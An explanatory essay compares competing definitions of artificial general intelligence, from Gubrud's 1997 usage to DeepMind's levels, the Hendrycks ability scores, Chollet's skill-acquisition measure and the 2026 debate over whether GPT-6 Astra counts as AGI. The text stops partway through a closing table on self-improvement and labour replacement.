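# Definitions of AGI, the test of replacing human labour, and whether rapid self-improvement would follow

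## What the dispute about AGI is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability at roughly the human level. Several of the largest AI companies say their goal is to build it, but people do not agree on what a system must do to qualify. The rival definitions use different measures. Some people count the tasks that a machine does as well as a person, others count the jobs it could take over, and others look at how quickly it picks up an unfamiliar skill. Two people can therefore agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. For this reason, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that better evidence about the machines will not settle the dispute by itself.

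### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term AGI is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in which Mark Gubrud asked how the balance of power would change once factories and armies could run without people. He defined AGI as "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and ...", can reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military role.

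The term arose again about five years later, apparently independently of that paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". "Strong AI" was already in use, but it implied that everyone else's work was weak, and philosophers used it for a thesis about whether machines that behave as if they have minds really have them. "General" also recalled the g factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

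The name suited a small group who wanted to return to the field's original ambition after the lean years of the 1990s. Goertzel told George Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that if you talked then about building thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase".

Companies adopted AGI as a goal. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and made it the company's mission. A year later, *The OpenAI Mission*, by two of the company's founders, Brockman and Sutskever, presented a new legal structure as a way to raise more capital for building AGI. Microsoft has since invested more than $13 billion in the company, according to Fortune (2025). People who write for governments and armed forces have returned to using the term in discussions of international security, the subject Gubrud began with.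 Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) wrote *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* for RAND, a US public policy research organisation.

### Three questions under one name

Gubrud's paper already discussed three matters that later writers have often conflated. The first was the ability to reason with general knowledge. The second was the effect on work, as machines with this ability would replace human brains in running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. The third was the possibility that human-level systems could help to engineer their own successors and produce "an explosion of intelligence".

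The dispute involves three questions: what a system can do, how it affects human work, and how fast capabilities grow afterwards. An answer to one does not settle the others. Automatic telephone exchanges replaced operators without having any general ability. A system might handle most office work and still improve at the same steady pace as before, if progress were limited by the supply of chips rather than researchers. Faster progress could also come before job losses, the reverse of the order people usually imagine. An AI that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at everything else might speed up the field before it replaced any accountants.

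OpenAI's definition of AGI mixes ability with work. "Outperform" describes what a system can do, while "economically valuable work" has to be judged by evidence from the labour market. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that the model's launch materials included no score on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of real-world occupational work. The omission does not prove that the model falls short, but it means OpenAI was arguing for the AGI label from ability on scattered specialist tests, although it had defined the label by work.

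### Narrow and general, tasks and jobs

A narrow system does well at one kind of problem and cannot apply what it has learned to other kinds. *Artificial general intelligence*, from the engineers' association IEEE, gives translation, protein structure prediction and game play as examples. Combining many narrow programs would not obviously produce a general one. *What is AGI?*, an explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes such a "Kludge AI", superhuman at a few things and terrible at most. Individual people have much the same uneven profile, but a person can take on a fairly arbitrary new problem and apply earlier learning to it, which the kludge might not be able to do. Generality comes in degrees, and Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence is totally general.

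How general a system is doesn't determine how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Large language models are the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots. The first ones could barely stay on topic, but people could ask them about nearly anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI therefore arrived with them. Most definitions require both breadth and human-level performance, and they reserve "superintelligence" for AI far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. But *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, treats AGI and superintelligence as two names for the same thing. A reader who confuses one author's definition of AGI with another's can misread a forecast of its arrival by decades.

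A task is one piece of work with a result that somebody can check, such as reconciling an account or drafting a clause. A job is the bundle of tasks for which an employer holds one person responsible, including noticing what needs doing next. Skill at individual tasks does not translate simply into skill at a job. If a job has twenty tasks that must all go right, and a machine succeeds at each one 95% of the time, it completes the whole job without a mistake with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, assuming its failures are independent. A machine that does eighteen of the twenty tasks perfectly but cannot do the other two has not replaced anyone outright. The employer may hire fewer people, give each of them more clients, or change nothing.

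A definition of AGI based on replacing human labour can require either that AI could do a job at acceptable quality and cost (feasibility) or that employers have actually handed the job over (adoption). Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, faced this choice when he proposed an "employment test" to replace Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. MIRI recounts that Nilsson first wanted programs to perform the jobs people ordinarily perform, then softened this to being able to automate them, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did.

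Modern definitions still blur the difference between what AI can do and what it is already used to do. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines the term as "AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level", which could describe either. METR is clearer about the effects on jobs and wages, which it says depend on adoption rates and regulatory barriers as well as on what the systems can do. Licensing rules, liability, old software and customers who prefer a person can all delay adoption for years after it becomes feasible. A firm can also adopt AI before it can do the work, for example by dismissing staff on the strength of a demonstration.

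### Three kinds of growth

Growth is linear when a quantity gains the same amount in every period. It is exponential when the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period. Its doubling time T is then constant, and its size after time t is the starting size times 2^(t/T). Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time shrinks. In the table, all three quantities start at 1, and the faster-than-exponential one doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, three times in the third, and so on.

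| Year | Linear: adds 1 a year | Exponential: doubles every 12 months | Faster than exponential | Average doubling time that year, last column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 months |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 months |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 4 months |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 1,024 | 3 months |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 32,768 | 2.4 months |

The three kinds of growth give identical results after one year, which is one reason a short run of data rarely shows which kind is under way. Exponential growth can also be slow. Savings at 2% interest, for example, take 35 years to double.

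In a more extreme form of faster-than-exponential growth, a quantity would in theory become infinite on a definite date. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 years. This is the mathematical idea behind the "technological singularity", which Gubrud described as progress accelerating "to an essentially infinite pace". No physical process can follow the curve to its end, but people can sensibly argue about whether AI progress would follow it for a while, and how far.

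Several measures of AI already grow exponentially, including the computing power used to train the largest models and the length of the software tasks that models can complete, which has been doubling in a matter of months. A prediction that AGI will make capabilities grow exponentially could therefore come true even if the existing trend didn't change. Predicting an intelligence explosion is a stronger claim, because it means that AI will speed up its own improvement by contributing to research, so that the doubling time keeps falling.

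In an intermediate case, AI assistants make researchers twice as productive, once, and the doubling time drops from twelve months to six and stays there. Over five years, this would turn a 32-fold gain into a 1,024-fold one, which would matter a great deal. Growth would still be exponential both before and after the speedup, and the speedup alone would not show that another was coming.

### What a definition is for

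People want a definition of AGI for different reasons, and a definition that suits one purpose may not suit another. The example with the most money at stake is OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the story from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter was far too vague for this purpose, and OpenAI alone could decide when it had been met. Fortune reports that Microsoft was said to fear a premature announcement.

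A 2023 agreement, which came to light the following year, reportedly defined AGI instead as systems able to generate the maximum profits due to the earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under terms that OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". That September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was welcoming reporters to "the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him describing AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

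Parties to a contract want a test that an outsider can check and neither side can manipulate. Profit meets those requirements fairly well, which is presumably why the lawyers chose it, but it is close to useless as a measure of intelligence. A company can make $100 billion from narrow software that sells advertising, and a system of extraordinary ability will earn little if its makers keep it in the laboratory.

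Forecasters need a definition that they fix in advance and that tracks the consequence they care about. Aguilera Briones cites an expert survey in which the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while full automation of labour did not reach even odds until 2116. The researchers answered in 2023, and progress since then makes the dates look stale, but the 69-year gap between two conditions that sound nearly alike is harder to dismiss. The first question concerned tasks and the second whole occupations. Someone forecasting unemployment should care about adoption across occupations, whereas someone forecasting an intelligence explosion can ignore most occupations and watch AI research.

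Timing matters most for precautions. A safeguard that takes effect only after AGI has plainly arrived is too late, so people designing safeguards will accept some false alarms to get an early signal. They will also look at what AI can do rather than whether it has been adopted, since a dangerous ability exists before anyone has bought it. OpenAI's charter contains a trigger of this kind. The company promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical condition would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which is a forecast that still depends on how AGI is defined.

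Developers' more recent safety rules mostly set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities rather than for AGI. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning roughly that it might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the company had slowed the release to add safety testing once it judged that the model could reach that level. OpenAI left users to decide whether the model was AGI.

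## Definitions by what a system can do

Several definitions of AGI are based on ability, and the ones companies use are short. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) quotes Google's definition, AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and Microsoft's, the point at which AI matches human performance at all tasks. Requiring "all" tasks instead of "most" could delay the date at which AI qualifies as AGI by many years. Neither company says whether it means an average adult, a trained specialist or the best person alive, which are very different standards. Researchers have tried to be more exact about what they measure and which people they compare AI with.

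### Success in every possible environment

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, published the most abstract definition in 2007 with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. They wanted a measure that would apply to any agent, human or not, and they defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They called the measure universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

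- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action from everything the agent has observed so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward cannot exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
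- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on some fixed computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others would score 0.125, while one that earned half the reward in all three would score about 0.079. The real sum covers infinitely many environments, but simple ones still count for far more than complex ones.

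Fletcher and Khan find the formula attractive because it does not depend on any resemblance to people. But no program can work out K for every environment, so nobody can compute the score exactly. The weights also depend on which computer one chooses at the start, and the formula ignores how long the agent's computation takes. It can rank two agents in principle, but it marks no point on its scale as human-level, so we cannot use it to decide whether either agent is AGI.

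Fletcher and Khan report that Pei Wang, another early AGI researcher, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while having too little knowledge and too few resources. By that standard, an agent that succeeds by trying every possibility is not showing intelligence.

### Levels of performance and breadth

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which replaces a single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance, measured mainly against adults who have the relevant skill. The other is breadth, either narrow (a clearly defined task or set of tasks) or general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills). The examples below are the ones they gave in 2023.

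| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | – |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Early rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
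| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

Aguilera Briones notes that the "Competent AGI" level matches what most people had previously meant by AGI. The researchers treated autonomy, or how much a person leaves to the machine, separately.

However, they did not specify which tasks to use, how many tasks make a system general, or how to establish the human benchmark, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* points out. Two people could therefore apply the grid to the same model and place it a level or two apart.

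DeepMind has since tried to fill these gaps. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. It proposes giving the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile shows the share of people the system beats on each faculty. A system that falls below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks that most people can do.

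They also recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, rather than the model alone. This is realistic because people use whole systems, but it can make the same model seem more or less intelligent depending on the software around it. They compare this to deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

### Ten abilities from psychology

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on how mental abilities correlate. They pick ten broad abilities, adapt the kinds of tests psychologists give people, and award up to 10% for each ability, with a total of 100% meaning AGI.

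| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory: storing new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory: retrieving it accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
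| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total score is less informative than the ten separate scores. A model with perfect marks for everything except storing new memories would reach 90%, which sounds nearly finished, yet it would forget each day's work overnight. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) accept that a system may be only as strong as its weakest ability, which is hard to reconcile with adding the ten scores. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to give priority to breadth, and different weights would produce a different percentage from the same results.

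A test that works well on people may measure something else in a machine. A person who can recite a long list of digits probably has a good memory for other things too, because human abilities are correlated in known ways. Nobody has shown that the same correlations hold for language models. Aguilera Briones argues that, in the psychological approach as a whole, a standard test procedure guarantees that other people can repeat a measurement, but not that it means the same thing for a machine as for a person.

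Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure human-level ability and do not predict how much work AI will automate. They also leave out physical skills. In August 2026 their website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the best-known number in the debate described a model that was a year old.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks all such lists of skills measure the wrong thing. A developer can achieve high performance on almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so high performance is weak evidence of how the system would handle something new. In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. His measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differ from what it had practised.

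Suppose two programs play an unfamiliar game equally well, one after ten million practice games and the other after only twenty games. Both would get the same rating for that game on the DeepMind grid, but Chollet would call the second far more intelligent. He would give a program no credit for playing the game well if the winning strategy came built in.

The early ARC-AGI puzzles apply this idea by showing a few pairs of coloured grids and asking for the rule that turns one into the other. Each puzzle has a new rule, and people generally find them easy. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles in the second version. The puzzles may measure only skill at that kind of puzzle. Their defenders answer that the rules are so varied, and so easy for people, that failing must show a real weakness. This argument works well for failure but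 much less well for success, because a system could learn abstract puzzles efficiently and still be inefficient at learning, say, the habits of a new client.

### Minimal AGI

Legg now often uses a much simpler standard than the 2007 formula. He defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. It need not match Einstein or Mozart; he reserves the term "full AGI" for systems that can. A system that fails at a mental task most people can do is not yet minimal AGI, however well it does at other tasks.

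A profile above the human median on all ten of DeepMind's faculties would come close to this standard, and Legg co-wrote the paper that proposed those profiles. Minimal AGI may be easier to reach than the median, because a typical person can do many things that half the population does better. But the score for a whole faculty is an average, so a system can score above the median and still be unable to do a particular thing.

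### Was GPT-6 Astra AGI?

In September 2026 two executives said that AGI had arrived, without using any of these definitions. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that "we're into the AGI era now", but that the model to "cross most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was less cautious. He posted that "AGI has arrived" and, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips.

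Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI had been achieved, according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026). If that was true, Astra could not have been the model that achieved it. OpenAI's official account did not call Astra AGI and listed benchmark results instead (The Next Web, 2026).

On 10 September the AGI Society, which supports research in the field, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) starts from the fact that no test of AGI is generally accepted. The tests it lists include Turing's imitation game and the "coffee test", in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Another, by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, places agents of any speed or ability in automatically generated environments, and is about as close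 as anyone has come to testing universal intelligence in practice.

The comparison shows that little of this testing has been done on Astra itself. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain, the AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the other proposed dimensions of intelligence. Astra's existing results are impressive but uneven. It completed 97.6% of tasks on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software; and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. The DeepMind definitions require the percentage of people Astra would beat, which these scores do not measure.

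The AGI Society also warned against giving Astra credit for another system's work. Within days of the two declarations, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. The result is therefore better evidence about OpenAI's research than about whether Astra, the product Huang named, is AGI.

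Applied to the evidence available that month, the five definitions give these results:

| Definition | What it measures | Result for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Expected reward across all computable environments | No result: nobody can compute the score, and the scale has no AGI threshold |
| Levels of AGI | Percentile of skilled adults, across a wide range of tasks | At least Emerging AGI; whether it is Competent depends on the choice of tasks |
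| *A Definition of AGI* | Share of ten human abilities | No published score; needs full marks on all ten |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Skill gained for a given amount of preparation | Strong evidence from one test, but no threshold for AGI |
| Minimal AGI | Cognitive tasks that people can typically do | Not established; one clear gap would rule it out |

The strongest case for calling Astra AGI rests on Chollet's definition. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best runs scored between 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's test, depending on the software connecting the model to it. ARC Prize nevertheless told Information Age readers that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The computer scientist Toby Walsh said the test covers the ability to adapt to new problems but leaves out many other parts of intelligence.

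Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people still decline to call GPT-6 AGI, argues that if a model had crossed the threshold, people would have stopped arguing about it, so the extent of the disagreement is itself evidence that AGI has not arrived. Even OpenAI's executives disagreed. One expected AGI by the end of the year, another put progress at 80%, and Brockman called it a spiritual concept. But this argument wrongly assumes that everyone is looking for the same threshold.

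### Did AGI arrive years ago?

Agüera y Arcas thinks AI is well past the threshold. In a 2023 essay, he and the AI researcher Peter Norvig argued that language models were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He told Musser that predicting the next word of any text requires knowledge of both grammar and the world the text describes. Language is therefore, in his view, an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. Brain damage can destroy a person's speech and leave their ability to do mathematics or play chess intact, but he sees no such separation in language models.

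The best reply is that people can give a model any task long before it can do all of them. GPT-4, one of that year's models, later scored only 27% on the Hendrycks scale, and zero for reasoning about new problems. Agüera y Arcas can accept this because he treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. DeepMind also separates them, and it called the same generation of chatbots "Emerging AGI". Much of this disagreement is about whether "AGI" should mean the start of general ability or general ability at the human level.

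### Is something essential still missing?

Goertzel and Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, deny that current systems qualify as AGI. Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet, or use so much computing power to answer a simple question. It would be more compact than a human mind and would have read less than we have, but would learn and reason better. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, but faster. He thought it still lacked a creative spark.

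Bach's standard is far above the human level, so a system could fail it and still satisfy most definitions of AGI. His complaint about efficiency is much closer to Chollet's definition, and it is persuasive because a person becomes a competent driver or lawyer after seeing a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs. Burnell and colleagues would answer that a definition should specify what a system accomplishes, not how, just as we call an aeroplane a flying machine although it uses more energy than a bird.

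Goertzel's observation is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a machine that did everything he could do, only faster, would be human-level AI by almost any definition. He is also an unusually capable human. The creative spark is the part of his objection that matters, but he offers no way to test for it.

Khoja and Hiscott give the most detailed reply to the general claim that something essential is missing. They asked what it would take to fix each ability on which GPT-5 had lost marks. On a test of spatial reasoning it scored 70.8% against a human average of 88.9%, but an earlier model had scored only 43.8% a little over a year before. Its failures at visual puzzles came largely from misreading the pictures, since leading models did much better when someone described the same puzzles in words. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close nearly all of the gaps. They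 thought storing new long-term memories would require a breakthrough, but one no larger than the invention of reasoning models in 2024. Khoja helped to write the Hendrycks definition, and the analysis covers only the gaps that the definition can detect, which would not include creativity if that is a separate ability.

### Marcus's ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, answered Huang within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, he objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He pointed to a test he had devised with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, for a bet about what AI could do by the end of 2027. Success at eight of the test's ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

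An educated person could do some of the tasks, at least with practice. The AI must follow a new film and summarise it without inventing anything, do the same for a novel, learn a new video game within hours, and write a biography or a legal brief free of made-up facts. It must write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code and turn mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The other three tasks are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

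Forrester, a research and consulting firm, objects that several of these tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The pass mark supports this objection, because a system must complete eight of the ten tasks and three of them mention a prize. No system can therefore pass without producing work at a level that almost no human reaches. Marcus also co-wrote the Hendrycks definition, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. In his defence, he and Brundage chose the tasks publicly and in advance, which neither Brockman nor Huang did. Astra's formal version of the Navier–Stokes proof is good evidence on one of the ten tasks, though a single proof does not show that Astra could formalise arbitrary proofs from the literature.

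### Is the term empty?

Other critics reject attempts to define AGI. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the people who offer them. They say that talk of AGI makes a program that predicts words sound capable of solving homelessness or climate change, helps companies attract private and public money, and gives politicians a reason to hold back regulation. They advise anyone who hears a promise about AGI to ask what social problems the speaker would like to cover up. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told *Scientific American* that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities, and some abilities interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning.

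September's events lend some support to Hanna and Bender's criticism, since one declaration came from the company selling the model and the other from the company selling the chips. But a claim can be true even if the person making it stands to gain, and researchers can use a word precisely even if executives use it vaguely. The Hendrycks definition is specific enough to test a model against, and GPT-5 did not meet it. It also measures ten abilities separately, so it does not require the single general intelligence that Gopnik denies. The political criticism still stands, because an exact definition in a research paper does little to restrain a chief executive who does not use it.

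### Scoring the definitions

Aguilera Briones proposes judging definitions of AGI by how well they would let independent evaluators settle a public claim that AGI has arrived. He sorts the definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement, and treats the view that no definition will do as a sixth position. He grades each as high, partial or low on five criteria: whether it can be tested, requires breadth, is clear about autonomy, specifies the standard of comparison, and keeps a stable meaning over time. He does not add up the grades. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a positive result, who certifies that result, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who can change the rules.

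He then tests the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He wrote this claim himself to represent a common argument.

| Family | Testable | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Does the claim pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performance on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, with a favourable choice of tasks |
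| Replacing human labour | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without labour evidence |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "Emerging" |
| Psychological tests | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Efficiency at learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| No definition will do | Low | – | – | – | – | Refuses the question |

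The claim passes only under the family of definitions with the worst grades of the five. Aguilera Briones attributes the claim's appeal to the phrase "well-educated adult", which suggests a broad comparison with a whole person, while the evidence covers only a selection of tasks on which the machine happens to do well. A defender of the claim could reply that the stricter families demand too much of a system that already does much of what such adults do at work. Aguilera Briones considers that reply legitimate, but says people should present it openly as an argument about which definition ought to count.

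The result partly reflects how he set up the exercise. He wrote the claim in terms of performance on tasks, so it unsurprisingly passes the family of definitions that counts performance on tasks. That family is a composite, and no particular researcher has defended it as a definition. The grades also give no basis for choosing between psychological tests and efficiency at learning, which receive identical marks although they measure quite different things. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, before Astra, and later results have surpassed the low ARC-AGI scores that counted against the claim.

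Aguilera Briones also selected the definitions, devised the criteria and did all the scoring himself. He acknowledges this and says independent evaluators would have to repeat the work before anyone could treat the method as validated. Grouping the definitions differently did not change the main result, but he designed the second grouping too.

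## The definition with three conditions

Some definitions of AGI combine several kinds of achievement. Aguilera Briones assigned each of these hybrids to the family of its main component, but one proposal has no obvious main component. It defines AGI as AI that learns from failure, improves itself and replaces human workers at scale. A system must do all three, so a model that passed every exam but never learned from failure would not qualify.

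This definition combines criteria that people have proposed separately, and no single text seems to state them all together.

### Who holds each condition

The learning condition resembles Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. The forum post *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* argues more bluntly that "general intelligence means learning fast". Its example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. The post argues that a person who played AlphaStar a hundred times over a month would come out ahead by finding its weaknesses. AlphaStar does not keep learning between games, and if it did, it would learn more than 2,500 times more slowly than its opponent.

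OpenAI's charter and Nilsson's employment test both define the goal by human work. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who opposes building AGI, defines it more literally in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) as AI that "can directly, one-for-one, replace workers". This would start with people who work with their minds and extend to many physical jobs once robots are good enough.

Fewer definitions require self-improvement. Aguirre's chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* lists it among the advantages advanced AI would have in competing with people, along with never getting tired and being easy to copy. In *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), the second level of AGI can replace people in many tasks but still needs people to create it, and only the third level, "Ultimate AGI", can improve without them.

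*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) comes closest to the full definition. Its scale for AI systems resembles the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by energy use. A "Full AGI" must match human professionals in every family of tasks, retain what it learns, and keep improving itself across many domains. It must also deliver finished work at a cost that competes with teams of experts. Chojecki does not specifically require learning from failure, but the system must keep working without human repairs when the software around it changes. The system does not have to replace anyone, as long as it is good and cheap enough that an employer could choose it.

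### An ability, a process and an effect

Learning from failure is an ability. Once a tester has decided what counts as learning, they can give one system a task, let it fail, and see whether it does better next time.

Self-improvement happens over several versions of a system. The evidence must show that the AI caused the improvement, since human engineers or extra computing power could have done so instead. Chojecki suggests separating these causes by comparing the AI with an unmodified copy. Suppose an AI rewrites part of its own software, and its score on a fixed set of tasks rises from 0.78 to 0.84. Over the same period, the copy's score rises from 0.78 to 0.80. The AI's change gets credit for the 0.04 difference between the final scores. If the AI did 90% of the work of proposing, making and checking the change, the credit falls to 0.036.

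Replacing human labour is an effect on the world. In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work, as OpenAI's definition requires, is "a property of the state of the world", and that testing for it in a laboratory would be a category error. For example, an AI might know enough to do a medical researcher's job but be unable to do it because society refuses to let machines run large experiments on people.

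The definition is awkward to apply because it combines such different conditions, but it has some advantages over a list of test scores. The AGI Society could report that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, but nobody had said what scores on these tests would amount to AGI. Scores also go out of date. Leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report. A system that keeps learning, by contrast, has to handle new tasks as they arise.

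A system can also score highly on a test without using the ability the test was meant to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a language model with internet access could play superhuman chess by downloading a chess program. This is a sensible way to win, but it is weak evidence of how the model would learn a job for which no such program exists.

Under the definition, strength in one area cannot make up for total failure in another. Chojecki applies the same principle by combining ten scores with a geometric mean. For two equally weighted scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. If either score were zero, the geometric mean would be zero.

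The three-condition definition does not set numerical thresholds for how fast a system must learn, how much of its improvement must be its own work, or how many workers count as "at scale". Without these thresholds, it is as open to dispute as the definition in OpenAI's charter.

### Can a system meet one condition without the others?

Three imaginary systems, each meeting exactly one condition, can show whether the conditions are independent. If all three systems are possible, no condition implies either of the others.

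| System | Learns from failure | Improves itself | Replaces workers at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist that designs better AI but can do no other job | No | Yes | No |
| A fixed model that replaces most clerks | No | No | Yes |
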